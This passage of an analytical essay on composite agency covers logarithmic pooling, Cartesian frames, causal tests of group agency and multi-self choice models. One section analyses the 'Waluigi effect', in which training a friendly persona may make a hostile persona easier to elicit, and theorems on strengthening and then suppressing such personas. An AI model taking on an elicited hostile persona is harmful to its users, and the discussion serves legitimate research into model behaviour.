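The general proof uses the same idea. Each member has a private favourite that the others almost rule out, and all members give most of their probability to a shared default. Multiplying the distributions nearly eliminates the private favourites, so the default ends up with almost all the probability. Lee and colleagues' construction uses $n + 1$ outcomes for $n$ members and works for any weights, as long as no member has all the weight.

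For some groups, no choice of weights benefits every member. Suppose three partners each give a different beer a probability of 0.9 and the other two beers 0.05 each. A partner gains only if the group gives that partner's favourite a probability above 0.9, and two beers can't both have a probability that high. Lee and colleagues' proof assumes that no weight falls below some small minimum, but this example doesn't need that assumption. No other way of combining the three distributions would benefit all three partners either.

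Near-copies of one agent don't all gain from pooling either. If all the members are identical, the pool is identical to them and nobody gains. If we alter each copy slightly while keeping the pool fixed, the weighted sum of the members' gains is zero to a first approximation, so when one member gains, another typically loses. A group in which everyone gains therefore needs members that differ substantially but all find some of the same outcomes likely.

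### What the gains measure

These gains differ from the usual gains of joining a group, such as a firm or an alliance, which helps its members get things they can't get alone. Here, each member compares the group with having its own distribution decide everything, which amounts to complete control. A member can gain by giving up that control only because it uses the control badly. Alice likes brown ale best, but alone she brews stout 30% of the time. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would always brew brown ale and would have nothing to gain from Bob.

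The measure $E_P[\log P_i]$ is a weighted average of the fixed numbers $\log P_i(o)$, so it is linear in the group's distribution. It is highest when the group is certain to produce the member's most likely outcome. If the brewery made only brown ale, Alice and Bob would each gain 0.260, three times as much as they gain from the pool. Alice could also gain more than she does from the pool without involving Bob. If she squared each of her own probabilities and rescaled them to sum to 1, she would choose brown ale 84% of the time and stout 16%, and gain 0.129.

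We can see how much depends on concentration by writing the gap in terms of *entropy*, $H(P) = -\sum_o P(o)\log P(o)$, which is higher the more evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$\Delta_i = H(P_i) - H(P) - D_{KL}(P\,\|\,P_i)$$

Since the divergence is never negative, a member can gain only if the group's distribution has lower entropy than its own. Alice and Bob each have an entropy of 0.618, and their pool has 0.223. A strictly unanimous group must therefore be more decisive than each of its members. Lee and colleagues prove that no member can gain from a group whose distribution is uniform, which follows directly from the formula because the uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy.

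One could defend the measure for agents that can't control their own randomness. A person who can't decide between three plans might do better with friends who rule two of them out. But if a member instead judged the group by how closely the group's distribution matched its own, no group could do better than the member acting alone. Ngo's proposal to judge plans by their distance from a vote uses this kind of standard.

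Lee and colleagues justify the logarithm by pointing out that developers train language models to maximise the log-probability they give to existing text. In training, the text is fixed and the model's distribution changes, so the model does best by matching how often each continuation occurs. In the welfare gap, the member's distribution is fixed and the group's behaviour changes, so the group does best for that member by producing the member's favourite every time. Because the logarithm rewards different behaviour in the two cases, the training objective doesn't justify using it in the welfare gap.

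The assumption that goals and predictions match also matters. Lee and colleagues start with a more general version in which a member's welfare can be any function of the outcome. In that version, pooling can benefit both members even when there are only two outcomes. Suppose Alice's distribution gives lager 0.9 though she wants stout, and Bob's gives stout 0.9 though he wants lager. The pool gives each beer 0.5, so both are much more likely to get what they want than they would be alone. But these are odd agents, because on their own they mostly bring about what they don't want.

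Another difficulty is that the brewery's behavior depends on what we count as an outcome, even when nothing about the partners changes. Alice and Bob each give a total probability of 0.301 to beers other than brown ale. If we treat "something else" as one outcome, their distributions are identical, the pool also gives it 0.301, and neither partner gains. If we list stout and lager separately, the pool gives them a total of 0.047 and both partners gain.

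Linear pools avoid this problem because averaging gives the same total whether we merge the outcomes before or after. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can have both this property and external Bayesianity, although adopting one member's distribution satisfies both. It also cites Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, who argued that a pooled distribution isn't any individual's belief and so needn't behave like one. That reply doesn't work for this theory, which treats the group as another agent. The pieces of text that a language model can produce next may provide a natural list of outcomes, but a brewery or a person has no such list.

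Members can gain even more by exaggerating in a logarithmic pool than in an average. Suppose Alice gives stout 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.3. If both report honestly, the pool gives stout 0.57. If Alice reports 0.99, the pool rises to 0.87. If she reports 1, she vetoes every other outcome and the pool gives stout 1. If Bob responds by reporting 0, every outcome has a product of zero and the pool is undefined. Lee and colleagues take the members' distributions as given, so their theory describes what a group of known parts would do but doesn't explain how the parts could come to trust one another's reports.

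### Splitting and recombining members

Logarithmic pools make it easy to split an agent into parts and recombine them. Suppose Alice has a weight of 1/2 in the brewery and consists of two drives with equal influence over her. We can replace her with the two drives, each with a weight of 1/4, because

$$\Big(P_{1}^{1/2}\,P_{2}^{1/2}\Big)^{1/2} = P_{1}^{1/4}\,P_{2}^{1/4}$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the drives' distributions. The brewery's distribution stays exactly the same. As with Nash's product, this works only if the parts share the weight of the member they came from.

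Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can also be a pool of as many different parts as we like. With two parts of equal weight, we can choose $P_2$ freely and solve for the other part:

$$P_1(o) \propto \frac{P(o)^2}{P_2(o)}$$

Suppose the brewery gives brown ale, stout and lager probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If we choose to give one of its two parts the reverse probabilities, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the other must have 0.77, 0.18 and 0.05. If we instead make one part indifferent, with a probability of 1/3 for each beer, the other must have 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Even if several parts are fixed in advance, we can always complete the set by adding two more, provided that none of the fixed parts gives zero probability to something the whole sometimes does.

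A theory that allows a person to have a drive to eat and a drive to sleep is useful, but this one is so flexible that it allows nearly any drive, as long as another drive compensates for it. The brewery's behaviour is not evidence for any one of these divisions over another.

Requiring every part to gain would rule some divisions out, but benefits don't pass reliably from a member to its parts. Suppose we split Alice into two drives with equal weights:

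| | Brown ale | Stout | Lager | Gain from the brewery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.699 | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0.086 |
| First drive | 0.188 | 0.809 | 0.003 | −1.23 |
| Second drive | 0.959 | 0.041 | 0.0001 | −0.15 |

The two drives' distributions pool to exactly Alice's. Alice gains from the brewery, but both drives lose. The first favors stout, which the brewery hardly ever makes. The second favors brown ale, but its preference is already stronger than the brewery's. Lee and colleagues prove that we can make a part's loss as large as we like by having it give almost no probability to something the group does fairly often. Parts still gain if they are copies, or close enough to copies, of a member that gains.

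The same rule combines distributions at every level, but the condition that makes a group worth joining can hold at one level and fail at another. A brewery may suit both of its owners but none of their drives, so whether we call it unanimous depends on whether we count the owners or their drives as its members.

A strictly unanimous group can stay strictly unanimous when its pooled distribution changes slightly, if its members change too. To move the pooled distribution from $P$ to a nearby $P'$, we can multiply each member's $P_i(o)$ by $P'(o)/P(o)$ and rescale. The new members pool to $P'$ with the same weights. Their gains change smoothly, so they all stay positive if $P'$ is close enough to $P$.

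How small that is depends on the group. If Alice and Bob's brewery raises stout from 2.4% to 4% at the expense of brown ale, this recipe turns Alice's gain of 0.086 into a loss of about 0.03. Some other pair of members might still both gain from the new brewery, which is all the theorem requires. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the original Alice and Bob would be happy with the change.

### Personas in a language model

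Lee and colleagues developed the theory with language models in mind. At each step, such a model scores every *token* (a word or part of a word) that could come next, then exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities. If we write the scores as a weighted sum of several components' log-probabilities, the model's distribution is a logarithmic pool of those components. The theory exactly matches the last step of the model's calculation. But the same arithmetic applies to any way of dividing up the scores, so the match is no evidence that the components are agents.

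The application concerns the *Waluigi effect*, the claim that training a model to be helpful, for example, can make it easier to elicit hostile behaviour from it. The effect is named after a Nintendo character, the rival of the good-natured Luigi. One informal explanation is that specifying a particular friendly character takes a lot of information, but specifying that character's opposite then takes very little more. Another is that fiction contains many villains who pretend to be friendly. Much of the evidence consists of conversations with early chatbots, and sceptics replied that training seemed to make some chatbots more resistant to prompts that elicit hostile behaviour.

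Suppose a model can give only a friendly or a hostile reply, and its behaviour is a pool of four components. Since there are only two outcomes, the model's log-odds of a friendly reply are the weighted average of the components' log-odds. We now raise the friendly component's weight from 0.3 to 0.4 but keep the model's behaviour the same. The table gives two ways to do this.

| Component | Log-odds of a friendly reply | Weight before | More weight on hostile | Less weight on polite |
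|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Polite | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hostile | −2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Whole model | | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In all three cases, the model gives a friendly reply 67% of the time. In the first solution, the hostile component's weight doubles, which is the Waluigi effect. In the second, the polite component's weight falls and the hostile component's weight stays the same.

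For more than two outcomes, Lee and colleagues define each component's *profile* as $v_i(o) = \log P_i(o) - E_P[\log P_i]$, which is positive for outcomes the component favours more than usual. If we change the weights by small amounts $\Delta\beta_i$, the model's distribution changes from $P$ to $P'$, where

$$\log\frac{P'(o)}{P(o)} \approx \sum_i \Delta\beta_i\, v_i(o)$$

A component is *aligned* with the friendly persona if the correlation between their profiles under $P$ is zero or positive, and *anti-aligned* if it is negative. If we increase the friendly persona's weight but limit the change in the whole model to less than this increase alone would cause, the other components must offset part or all of its effect. This is possible only if anti-aligned components gain weight or aligned ones lose it.

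Lee and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion for a model with just one anti-aligned component. They argue that this component must gain weight if no aligned component loses any. But the weights always add up to 1, so if the friendly persona gains weight and no other aligned component loses any, the anti-aligned component must lose weight. The Waluigi can gain weight only if some neutral or friendly component loses weight, as the neutral one does in the table. The general result still holds, but it doesn't determine which of the two kinds of offset will happen.

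The argument depends mainly on the requirement that the model's behaviour stay nearly fixed. Lee and colleagues give two reasons for this requirement. The first is that a small enough change preserves strict unanimity, but ordinary training doesn't reward unanimity among a model's components. The second is that developers often penalise a model during training for moving too far from its original distribution. This is realistic, but developers train a model to be helpful because they want its behaviour to change. If the penalty lets the model become as friendly as the extra weight would make it, nothing has to offset that weight.

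A second theorem concerns how to suppress bad behaviour. Let $A$ be the set of outcomes that developers want to avoid, and suppose they can change the model only by a small, fixed KL divergence. Lee and colleagues prove that bringing out the anti-aligned persona and then suppressing it reduces the probability of $A$ more, to a first approximation, than strengthening the friendly persona alone. Intuitively, each persona provides a direction in which to move the model, and having more directions lets developers get closer to the change that would reduce the probability of $A$ most. If the best available change achieves 60% of the ideal reduction, and an independent direction would achieve 30% alone, combining them achieves $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 67\%$.

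The comparison covers only the end results. It leaves out the danger of having the hostile persona active in the meantime and the chance that developers would not fully suppress it. Both theorems also describe only small changes, and long training may produce large ones.

Lee and colleagues describe the persona results as a theoretical baseline. They use "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as names for components of a probability model, and they accept that these components need not make sense to people or correspond to any circuit in a network. They don't identify the components of any trained model. Their factorisation theorem makes identifying them harder, because a model's output probabilities fit a pool with a hostile persona and a pool without one equally well.

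## Telling which groups are agents and what their parts are

The theories so far mostly start from a list of members and derive what those members form together, but an outsider often doesn't have the list. Someone looking at a row of market stalls may not know which belong to the same firm, and someone watching a single stallholder can't see her drives. A theory of composite agency therefore needs a test for which collections are agents and a way to find the parts of those that are. Dennett's idea, that a system is an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps us predict it, provides a standard for both tasks but no procedure for carrying them out.

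### Intent as a unique best choice

A commenter on Jan Kulveit's post offered a toy model that turns the first problem into a calculation. An agent chooses one decision from a set, and the decision and the state of the world together determine how likely each outcome is. We can ascribe intent to the agent if some belief and some utility function make its decision strictly better than every alternative. If ties were allowed, every decision would pass, because an agent that values all outcomes equally never has a better option. The agent's belief about the world may depend on which decision it makes.

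To test a group, we treat its members' choices as one joint decision and everyone else's choices as part of the world. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a penny. Each can lay their penny heads up, lay it tails up, or flip it. Nothing else affects the outcome, and both flip.

We can ascribe intent to Alice on her own. Suppose she wants the pennies to match, and she believes that Bob is good enough at predicting her to stop this whenever she makes a definite choice:

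| Alice's choice | What she expects Bob to do | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Tails | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 |
| Flip | Flip | 0.5 |

Flipping is Alice's unique best choice. The same is true of Bob if he wants the pennies to differ and believes that Alice can predict him. Both results depend on these beliefs. If Alice thought Bob's choice had nothing to do with hers, flipping would be worth exactly the average of choosing heads and choosing tails, so it could never beat both.

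If both partners flip their pennies, we can't ascribe intent to the pair. Each of the four possible outcomes has a probability of 1/4, so the pair's expected utility is the average of four numbers. If the pair values the outcomes at 4, 3, 2 and 1, for example, flipping is worth 2.5, while laying down the pennies in the way it likes best is worth 4. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no utility function makes flipping the unique best plan. Ascribing beliefs to the pair doesn't help either, because there is nothing outside the pair for it to have beliefs about. If both partners lay down heads, by contrast, their decision is the only best one under a utility of 1 for two heads and 0 for anything else.

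This verdict seems right for two people flipping coins, but it is easily overturned. Suppose Carol is standing nearby with a penny, and we count which side it shows as part of the outcome. Suppose also that the pair cares only about Carol's penny showing heads, and believes she will lay down heads if they both flip and tails otherwise. Flipping is then the pair's unique best plan, though nothing about Alice and Bob has changed. A usable test would need to rule out such far-fetched beliefs. The commenter called the model "extremely simplistic" and thought that a full theory would first need a better theory of single agents.

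The model also assumes that agents maximize expected utility. A group that ranks options by the product of its members' expected utilities may strictly prefer tossing a fair coin for a cake over giving it to either member. But no utility function over who gets the cake makes the toss the unique best option, so by this test the group's toss shows no intent.

### Watching a group adapt

A single decision is weak evidence of a goal. The evidence is stronger if behaviour changes to suit the goal when circumstances change. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) bases a test on this idea. The work is partly motivated by the concern that several simple AI systems might accidentally form a group with goals that none of them has.

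In the definition's main version, something is an agent with a certain utility function if its policy (its rule for responding to what it observes) is a best response under that function however the rest of the system behaves. A constant utility function makes every policy a best response, so anything is an agent in this sense. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two situations.

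For a group, they compare a detailed causal model, which includes the members, with a coarse one that treats the group as a single agent. One rule, $\tau$, translates detailed outcomes $V$ into coarse outcomes $V^*$. Another, $\omega$, translates interventions, such as a change in one member's preferences. The coarse model is valid if, for every intervention $y$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V);\, y\big) = P_{\text{coarse}}\big(V^*;\, \omega(y)\big)$$

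Changing the members and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as summarising the change and then running the coarse model. Heins's proposed test for schools of fish is similar, but it compares beliefs after new evidence rather than behaviour after an intervention.

Their first example is the *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions to get high scores from the critic, and the critic tries to make its scores predict the reward. Neither tries to get the reward itself. Suppose a brewer wants only to please a taster, and the taster wants only to predict sales. If stout would sell 40 barrels and lager 60, an accurate taster predicts this, so the brewer makes lager. If customers' tastes reverse, the taster changes her predictions and the brewer switches to stout. Together they behave like one agent that maximises sales.

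Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a coarse model of this kind is valid for a one-step actor-critic system, as Kenton and colleagues had suggested in 2023. The model also explains how the system can have an incentive to influence the state of the world that produces the reward, even though neither the actor nor the critic seems to have one when analysed separately. In the brewery's case, neither the brewer nor the taster has a reason to change customers' habits, but a single agent that maximises sales does.

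The actor and critic together form such an agent only if the critic is right about actions the actor doesn't take. Suppose stout would sell 80 barrels but the taster believes it would sell 10. The brewer never makes any, so the taster gets no sales figures that would reveal her mistake, and the pair keeps making lager.

### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how much different voting rules make a group behave like an agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its level of pollution $q$, and a citizen's utility is

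$$a q - b q^2 - d Q^2$$

where $Q$ is total pollution across all the countries, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ vary between citizens. They then lowered $a$ for various citizens, as a tax or an advertising campaign might, and worked out the new equilibrium among all the voters. For the coarse model, they gave each country a single utility function of the same form and trained a neural network to translate changes in the citizens into changes in the countries.

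They compared three voting rules. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule picks the level with the highest total utility and charges citizens for the effect of their votes on others, so that citizens do best by voting honestly. Median voting picks the middle vote. Random dictatorship uses the vote of one citizen chosen at random. The table gives the average error in predicting pollution, added up over the five countries.

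| Voting rule | Error if countries are agents | Error if we predict no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictatorship | 5.077 | 4.645 |

A country with two citizens, both with $b = 1$ and $d = 0$, shows why the first rule does so well. If $a$ is 6 for one and 2 for the other, they want pollution levels of 3 and 1. Their total utility (Harsanyi's weighted sum with equal weights) is $8q - 2q^2$, which is highest at 2. If a tax lowers the first citizen's $a$ to 4, the total becomes $6q - 2q^2$ and the best level falls to 1.5. A sum of utilities of this form has the same form, so the country reacts exactly as one large citizen would.

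Under median voting, the country reacts like its median voter, so modeling it as a single agent works well until an intervention makes a different citizen the median voter. That citizen may care more or less about total pollution. The coarse model assumes that interventions don't change how much a country cares about total pollution, which probably accounts for some of the extra error.

The result for random dictatorship is harder to interpret. Suppose half the citizens want a level of 2 and half want 8. Any single prediction between 2 and 8 is wrong by an average of 3, even with perfect knowledge of the country. In the simulation, predicting the average level before the intervention also produced a large error. The coarse model may therefore have failed because it predicted one number for the result of a lottery. A coarse model that predicted probabilities, as Waade and colleagues' model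 did, might do better. The definition of a valid model already involves comparing probabilities. This matters for Ngo's coalition, which chooses its goals by random ballot.

### Ruling agents out

A theorem by Jørgensen and colleagues gives conditions that rule out a group being a non-trivial agent. If each of the parts that make up the group's decision follows a fixed policy, which nothing else in the system can change, then the group can't have a policy that adapts. The theorem also requires that every change in the coarse model correspond to some change in the detailed one, and that the coarse model preserve the information on which the group acts.

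A model that blurs details can make a fixed policy look as if it changes. Suppose a stallholder always sells stout in heavy rain and lager in drizzle. If the model records only "rain", it will show her selling stout on rainy days in a stormy autumn and lager on rainy days in a drizzly spring, as though she had changed her policy to suit the season.

This way of excluding trivial agents can also exclude finished machines that Dennett's test counts as agents. Suppose the rules of chess changed so that the player who gets checkmated wins. A chess program that nobody retrains would play the same moves as before, so it is at best a trivial agent. Under the ordinary rules, it still passes Dennett's test, because assuming that it wants to win is the best way to predict its moves. The program and the engineers who would retrain it might pass both tests as a group.

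### Options crossed with an environment

Both tests require someone to propose a group and its members. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), which develops a framework Garrabrant published in 2020, offers a theory of which divisions are possible. A *Cartesian frame* is a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each state of the environment, and a possible world in each cell. The agent can freely choose any row. In symbols, the frame consists of a set of options $A$, a set of environments $E$ and a function from $A \times E$ to a set of worlds $W$.

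Suppose Alice decides what the brewery sells on Saturday, Bob decides where, and nothing else matters. Alice's frame is

| | Bob picks the fair | Bob picks the pub |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice picks stout** | Stout at the fair | Stout at the pub |
| **Alice picks lager** | Lager at the fair | Lager at the pub |

Alice and Bob are each part of the other's environment. The brewery's frame has a row for each of the four combinations and only one column, because nothing is left for its environment to determine.

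One frame is a *subagent* of another if we can get it by splitting up the larger agent's choice. The smaller agent settles part of the choice, and whatever settles the rest becomes part of the smaller agent's environment. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two basic kinds:

- A *multiplicative* subagent is like a member of a team. Alice is one, because the brewery's options are her options multiplied by Bob's.
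- An *additive* subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. If the brewery commits itself to staying away from the pub, it is an additive subagent of the brewery before the commitment.

The same definition therefore covers a group's members and a person's later selves. Someone who has made a promise is a subagent of the person she was before she made it. The relation is also transitive, so if a drive is a subagent of Alice and Alice is a subagent of the brewery, the drive is a subagent of the brewery.

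*Cartesian Frames* proves that every case of subagency is an additive step followed by a multiplicative one, though either step may change nothing. Suppose the partners agree never to sell lager at the pub, and to go to the fair whenever Alice picks lager, whatever Bob wants. In the additive step, the brewery gives up one of its four options. In the multiplicative step, it divides the remaining three between the partners. In Alice's new frame, both cells in the lager row contain "lager at the fair".

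In this framework, a group and its members can choose among different things, whereas the usual theory of voting requires them to choose among the same things. For example, Alice picks a beer, Bob picks a place and the brewery picks a combination of the two. Alice, Bob and the brewery are still objects of the same type, which is Jan Kulveit's first requirement. He complained that these objects represent actions better than beliefs or goals.

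The frame contains no probabilities, which an agent may need to choose between its options. In an example from the paper, a driver can take a seaside road or a highway. She rates the seaside road 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine, and the highway 5 in any weather. She then discovers a country road that she rates 6 in any weather. If she thinks the three kinds of weather are equally likely, the seaside road is worth 4.3 on average, so she should take the country road. If she gives sunshine a probability of 0.8 and cloud 0.2, the seaside road is worth 6.6 and is the best of the three. The frame is the same in both cases. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities to future work. They expect utilities to be easier to add, and the ratings in this example already serve as utilities.

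The framework also doesn't identify an agent's true parts. We divided the brewery's four options into a choice of beer and a choice of place. One part could instead choose the beer while the other chooses whether to send it to its usual market, which is the pub for stout and the fair for lager. Or one part could choose the place while the other chooses whether to follow the usual pattern. Each division produces all four combinations exactly once, so all three are equally valid mathematically, even if only one matches two people with separate jobs.

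### Building wholes of the same type as their parts

Other researchers have used category theory, the branch of mathematics behind Cartesian frames, to build wholes that can themselves be parts of larger wholes. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2018) does this for game theory. It defines an *open game* as a piece of a game that receives observations and produces moves, then receives payoffs and passes them back to earlier pieces. Connecting two open games, either one after the other or side by side, produces another open game.

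A composite open game need not have a goal, however. Its standard for good play comes from the players, each of whom must have no reason to change strategy alone. In the Stag Hunt, hunting hare together and hunting stag together both meet this standard. The composite doesn't rank one above the other, although both hunters do better with stag. Open games therefore meet the requirement of a common type and can describe conflict among the parts, but a composite open game isn't an agent in Kulveit's sense.

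Shapiro and Spivak (2022) came closer for beliefs in *Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories*. An *operad* is a collection of operations, each with several inputs and one output, and rules for plugging one operation into another. In the paper's prediction market, the inputs are the members' forecasts and the output is the group's forecast, an average weighted by the members' standing. After each outcome, a member's standing changes in proportion to the probability the member gave that outcome, as under Critch's rule. Since the output is also a forecast, a market can be a member of a larger one.

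Suppose Alice gives rain a probability of 0.8, the average of her two drives' forecasts of 0.9 and 0.7, and Bob gives it 0.3. Alice and Bob start with equal weight in the brewery. If it rains, Alice's weight rises to 0.73, as before, and the first drive's share of Alice rises to 0.9/1.6 ≈ 0.56, which gives that drive 41% of the total influence. If the two drives had instead joined the brewery directly, each with a quarter of the weight, the first would also have ended up with 0.225/0.55 ≈ 41%.

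The same rule therefore works at every level, and each level can hold its own beliefs. But these markets produce forecasts rather than goals, so they can't represent a brewery that wants more loyal employees, or an employee who would rather see stout served than predict sales correctly.

### How many selves it takes to explain anything

It is hard to infer an agent's parts from its choices alone, because a large enough group of parts can usually explain any choices. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, study theories in which several selves' preferences combine to produce a decision. They find that such a theory typically has no testable implications unless it limits the number of selves, even if it specifies exactly how the preferences combine.

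How much this matters depends on the rule for combining preferences. If a person maximises a fixed sum of her selves' utilities, adding selves explains nothing new, because the sum is itself a single utility function. Ambrus and Rozen consider rules that can depend on the menu, the set of options on offer.

Suppose a customer chooses lager when the menu is stout and lager, but stout when the menu also includes porter. No single ranking produces both choices. Now suppose she has three selves with these utilities:

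| | Stout | Lager | Porter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First self | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Second self | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Third self | 9 | 10 | 0 |

We combine them by rescaling each self's utilities so that the worst option on the menu scores 0 and the best scores 1, then adding up the scores. Without porter, lager beats stout by 2 to 1, because two selves prefer it and rescaling makes their slight preference count as a full point. With porter on the menu, those two selves give lager 1 and stout 0.9, because they like porter much less than either. Stout now scores 2.8, lager 2 and porter 0.5, so she orders stout.

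*Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2012), an earlier version of the work, measures how far a pattern of choices is from what a single rational self would do. It shows that if the rule for combining preferences also meets a condition about rescaling utilities, a theory generically needs at most five selves, or "reasons", for each "mistake". A customer with 20 mistakes would need at most about 100 selves.

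We can see how much these extra selves can explain by counting the possible patterns of choice. With three beers, there are four menus that offer a real choice: three pairs and the full list. Someone could choose from these menus in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways, and only six fit a single ranking. With four beers, there are 20,736 patterns, of which 24 fit a single ranking. A theory with one self therefore rules out nearly all patterns, but if it can add selves without limit, it may rule out none. Lee and colleagues' factorisation result creates a similar problem for probabilities.

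Limiting the number of selves restores some testable content, so Ambrus and Rozen recommend collecting reliable information about how many there are. This is easy for a household or a board of directors but much harder for a person, because psychologists would need to find out how many drives she has without relying on the choices they want to explain.

A stricter rule for combining preferences also helps. Wentworth's veto committee, whatever its size, never accepts a series of changes that leads back to where it started. If an agent accepts such a series while its members' preferences stay fixed, it isn't a veto committee. This test can refute a theory of how the members' preferences combine, but it doesn't identify the members.

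### Finding the parts by changing them

We can learn more by intervening on a group than by only observing its choices. Suppose we think a household's spending is a compromise between two people. We can raise one person's wages and check whether spending shifts towards what that person likes. Jørgensen and colleagues do this in a simulation, where they change individual citizens and check whether their country changes as a single agent would.

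Their method can therefore use data to assess a proposed agent, but someone has to propose it first. Twenty people can form more than a million groups of two or more, and for each group a researcher would have to choose the variables, the form of the group's utility function and the range of interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest extending inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, to several levels. That approach faces a similar ambiguity, because even for a single agent, many goals usually fit the same behaviour.

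Interventions are also most practical where the members are easy to find. An experimenter can tax one citizen without taxing the others. To test a theory about a person's drives in the same way, she would need to change the drive to eat without changing the drive to sleep. She couldn't be sure she had done that unless she already knew the boundary between the two drives.

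## Whether agency works the same way at every scale

When people call agency scale-free, they may mean any of three things:

- The same mathematics can describe agents at every level.
- Agents behave in the same ways at every level.
- No level is special, so a theory could equally well start from drives, people or states.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A bacterium and a whale obey the same equations for moving through water. But a whale that stops beating its tail glides on for many metres, while a bacterium that stops swimming halts within the width of an atom, because friction matters far more than momentum at its size. Firms might behave like people only because people run them. The two levels would then share their behaviour, but the people would still explain the firm's behaviour.

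The claim about mathematics is the easiest to support but the least informative. A logarithmic pool of logarithmic pools is another logarithmic pool, whether the members are drives or countries. But probability theory also describes both dice and elections, and that doesn't make them alike. In 2026 Ngo restated his view that the principles of agency are scale-free, and concluded that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI alignment, and vice versa. That conclusion requires the stronger claim that behaviour carries over from one level to another.

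### Parallels from cells to states

Ngo's evidence consists mostly of parallels. He compares the rivalry between goals in one mind to the rivalry between firms or states. He also points out that bodies consist of clusters of cells and companies of clusters of people, partly because clustering is efficient. One commenter on his proposal found "I cut, you choose" in most good methods of self-therapy, where the part of the mind that runs the session can offer the other parts something but can't force them to accept it.

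These parallels are suggestive, but nobody has set out to count the cases where they fail. People also design firms and states, and they describe their own minds in political terms, so some parallels would appear even if the levels worked quite differently. Listing parallels also doesn't answer another commenter's question about what observations would test such a theory.

Groups of cells are better evidence, because cells don't imitate people. In 2012, the biologists Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin disturbed the development of frog embryos so that the tadpoles had deformed faces, then measured the shape and position of the parts as the tadpoles grew. Over the first few months, the jaws and gill arches largely corrected themselves, and misplaced parts moved in ways they normally don't. If each part only moved a preset distance, a jaw that started a millimetre too far left would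 have stayed that far out of place.

In later experiments on flatworms, Levin's group changed the form that the cells build. They cut worms into pieces and briefly blocked the electrical connections between the cells. About a quarter of the pieces grew into worms with two heads. Most of the others looked normal, but when the researchers cut these again, in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads.

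By Dennett's test, this supports treating the cells as an agent with a goal, because by assuming they are building a normal face, we can predict where a jaw will go from a starting point that nobody has tried before. But a thermostat also corrects errors, and while the experiments extend goal-seeking below the level of the animal, they don't show cells bargaining, bluffing or voting as members of a coalition do.

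### What selection acts on

A commenter on Ngo's proposal argued that evolution makes the individual organism special. A person's organs and drives can only survive and reproduce together, so evolution favours parts that cooperate, whereas two citizens can succeed or fail separately, so evolution also favours competition between them. The commenter expected something similar in AI, because developers usually train a language model as a single agent, on text that individual humans wrote.

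The biologist William Hamilton gave a rule in 1964 that puts numbers on this difference. Evolution favours an act that costs the actor $c$ and benefits another by $b$ if $rb > c$, where $r$ measures how closely related the two are. Suppose an act costs 1 and gives the other 1.5:

| Actor and beneficiary | $r$ | $rb$ | Does evolution favour the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells of one body | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
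| Two worker ants whose queen mated once | 0.75 | 1.125 | Yes |
| Two human siblings | 0.5 | 0.75 | No |
| Two strangers | 0 | 0 | No |

So the objection is a serious problem for the claim that behaviour is the same at every level, but less of a problem for the claim about mathematics, since one inequality covers all four rows.

Whether a shared fate makes the organism special is harder to say. Bodies aren't perfectly united. Some male mice carry a stretch of DNA that sabotages sperm that lack it, and they pass it on to over 90% of their offspring instead of the usual half. The ancestors of animals were single cells, so organisms became united only after evolution had suppressed most of the conflict between cells. A shared fate evidently doesn't remove conflict from a mind either, since Ainslie's chooser abandons on day 10 the plan she made on day 0.

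Another commenter proposed that agents at different levels should have planning horizons proportional to the time selection takes to replace them. On this view, companies can make ten-year investments only if no rival could bankrupt them within about ten years. The range over which agents cooperate should likewise match the range over which selection acts. Ants in a colony, for example, mostly cooperate because they survive or die out together. The commenter admitted that this doesn't explain how millions of people build a country that starts a space programme, and suggested that sufficiently intelligent agents extend their values far beyond the group that selection favoured.

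The rule about time is at least testable. If it is right, firms should invest over shorter periods in industries where firms fail quickly. Even if they do, the causation might run the other way, because firms that plan further ahead may survive longer.

### Small groups and large ones

Size matters even among groups of the same kind. The commenter who raised the selection objection also expected communities below *Dunbar's number* to work differently from larger ones. This number, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar put at about 150, is the supposed limit on how many stable relationships a person can maintain. Below it, members can rely on knowing one another, and above it they need hierarchies or bureaucracies. A group of 10 contains 45 pairs of people, a group of 150 contains 11,175, and a group of 1,500 contains over a million.

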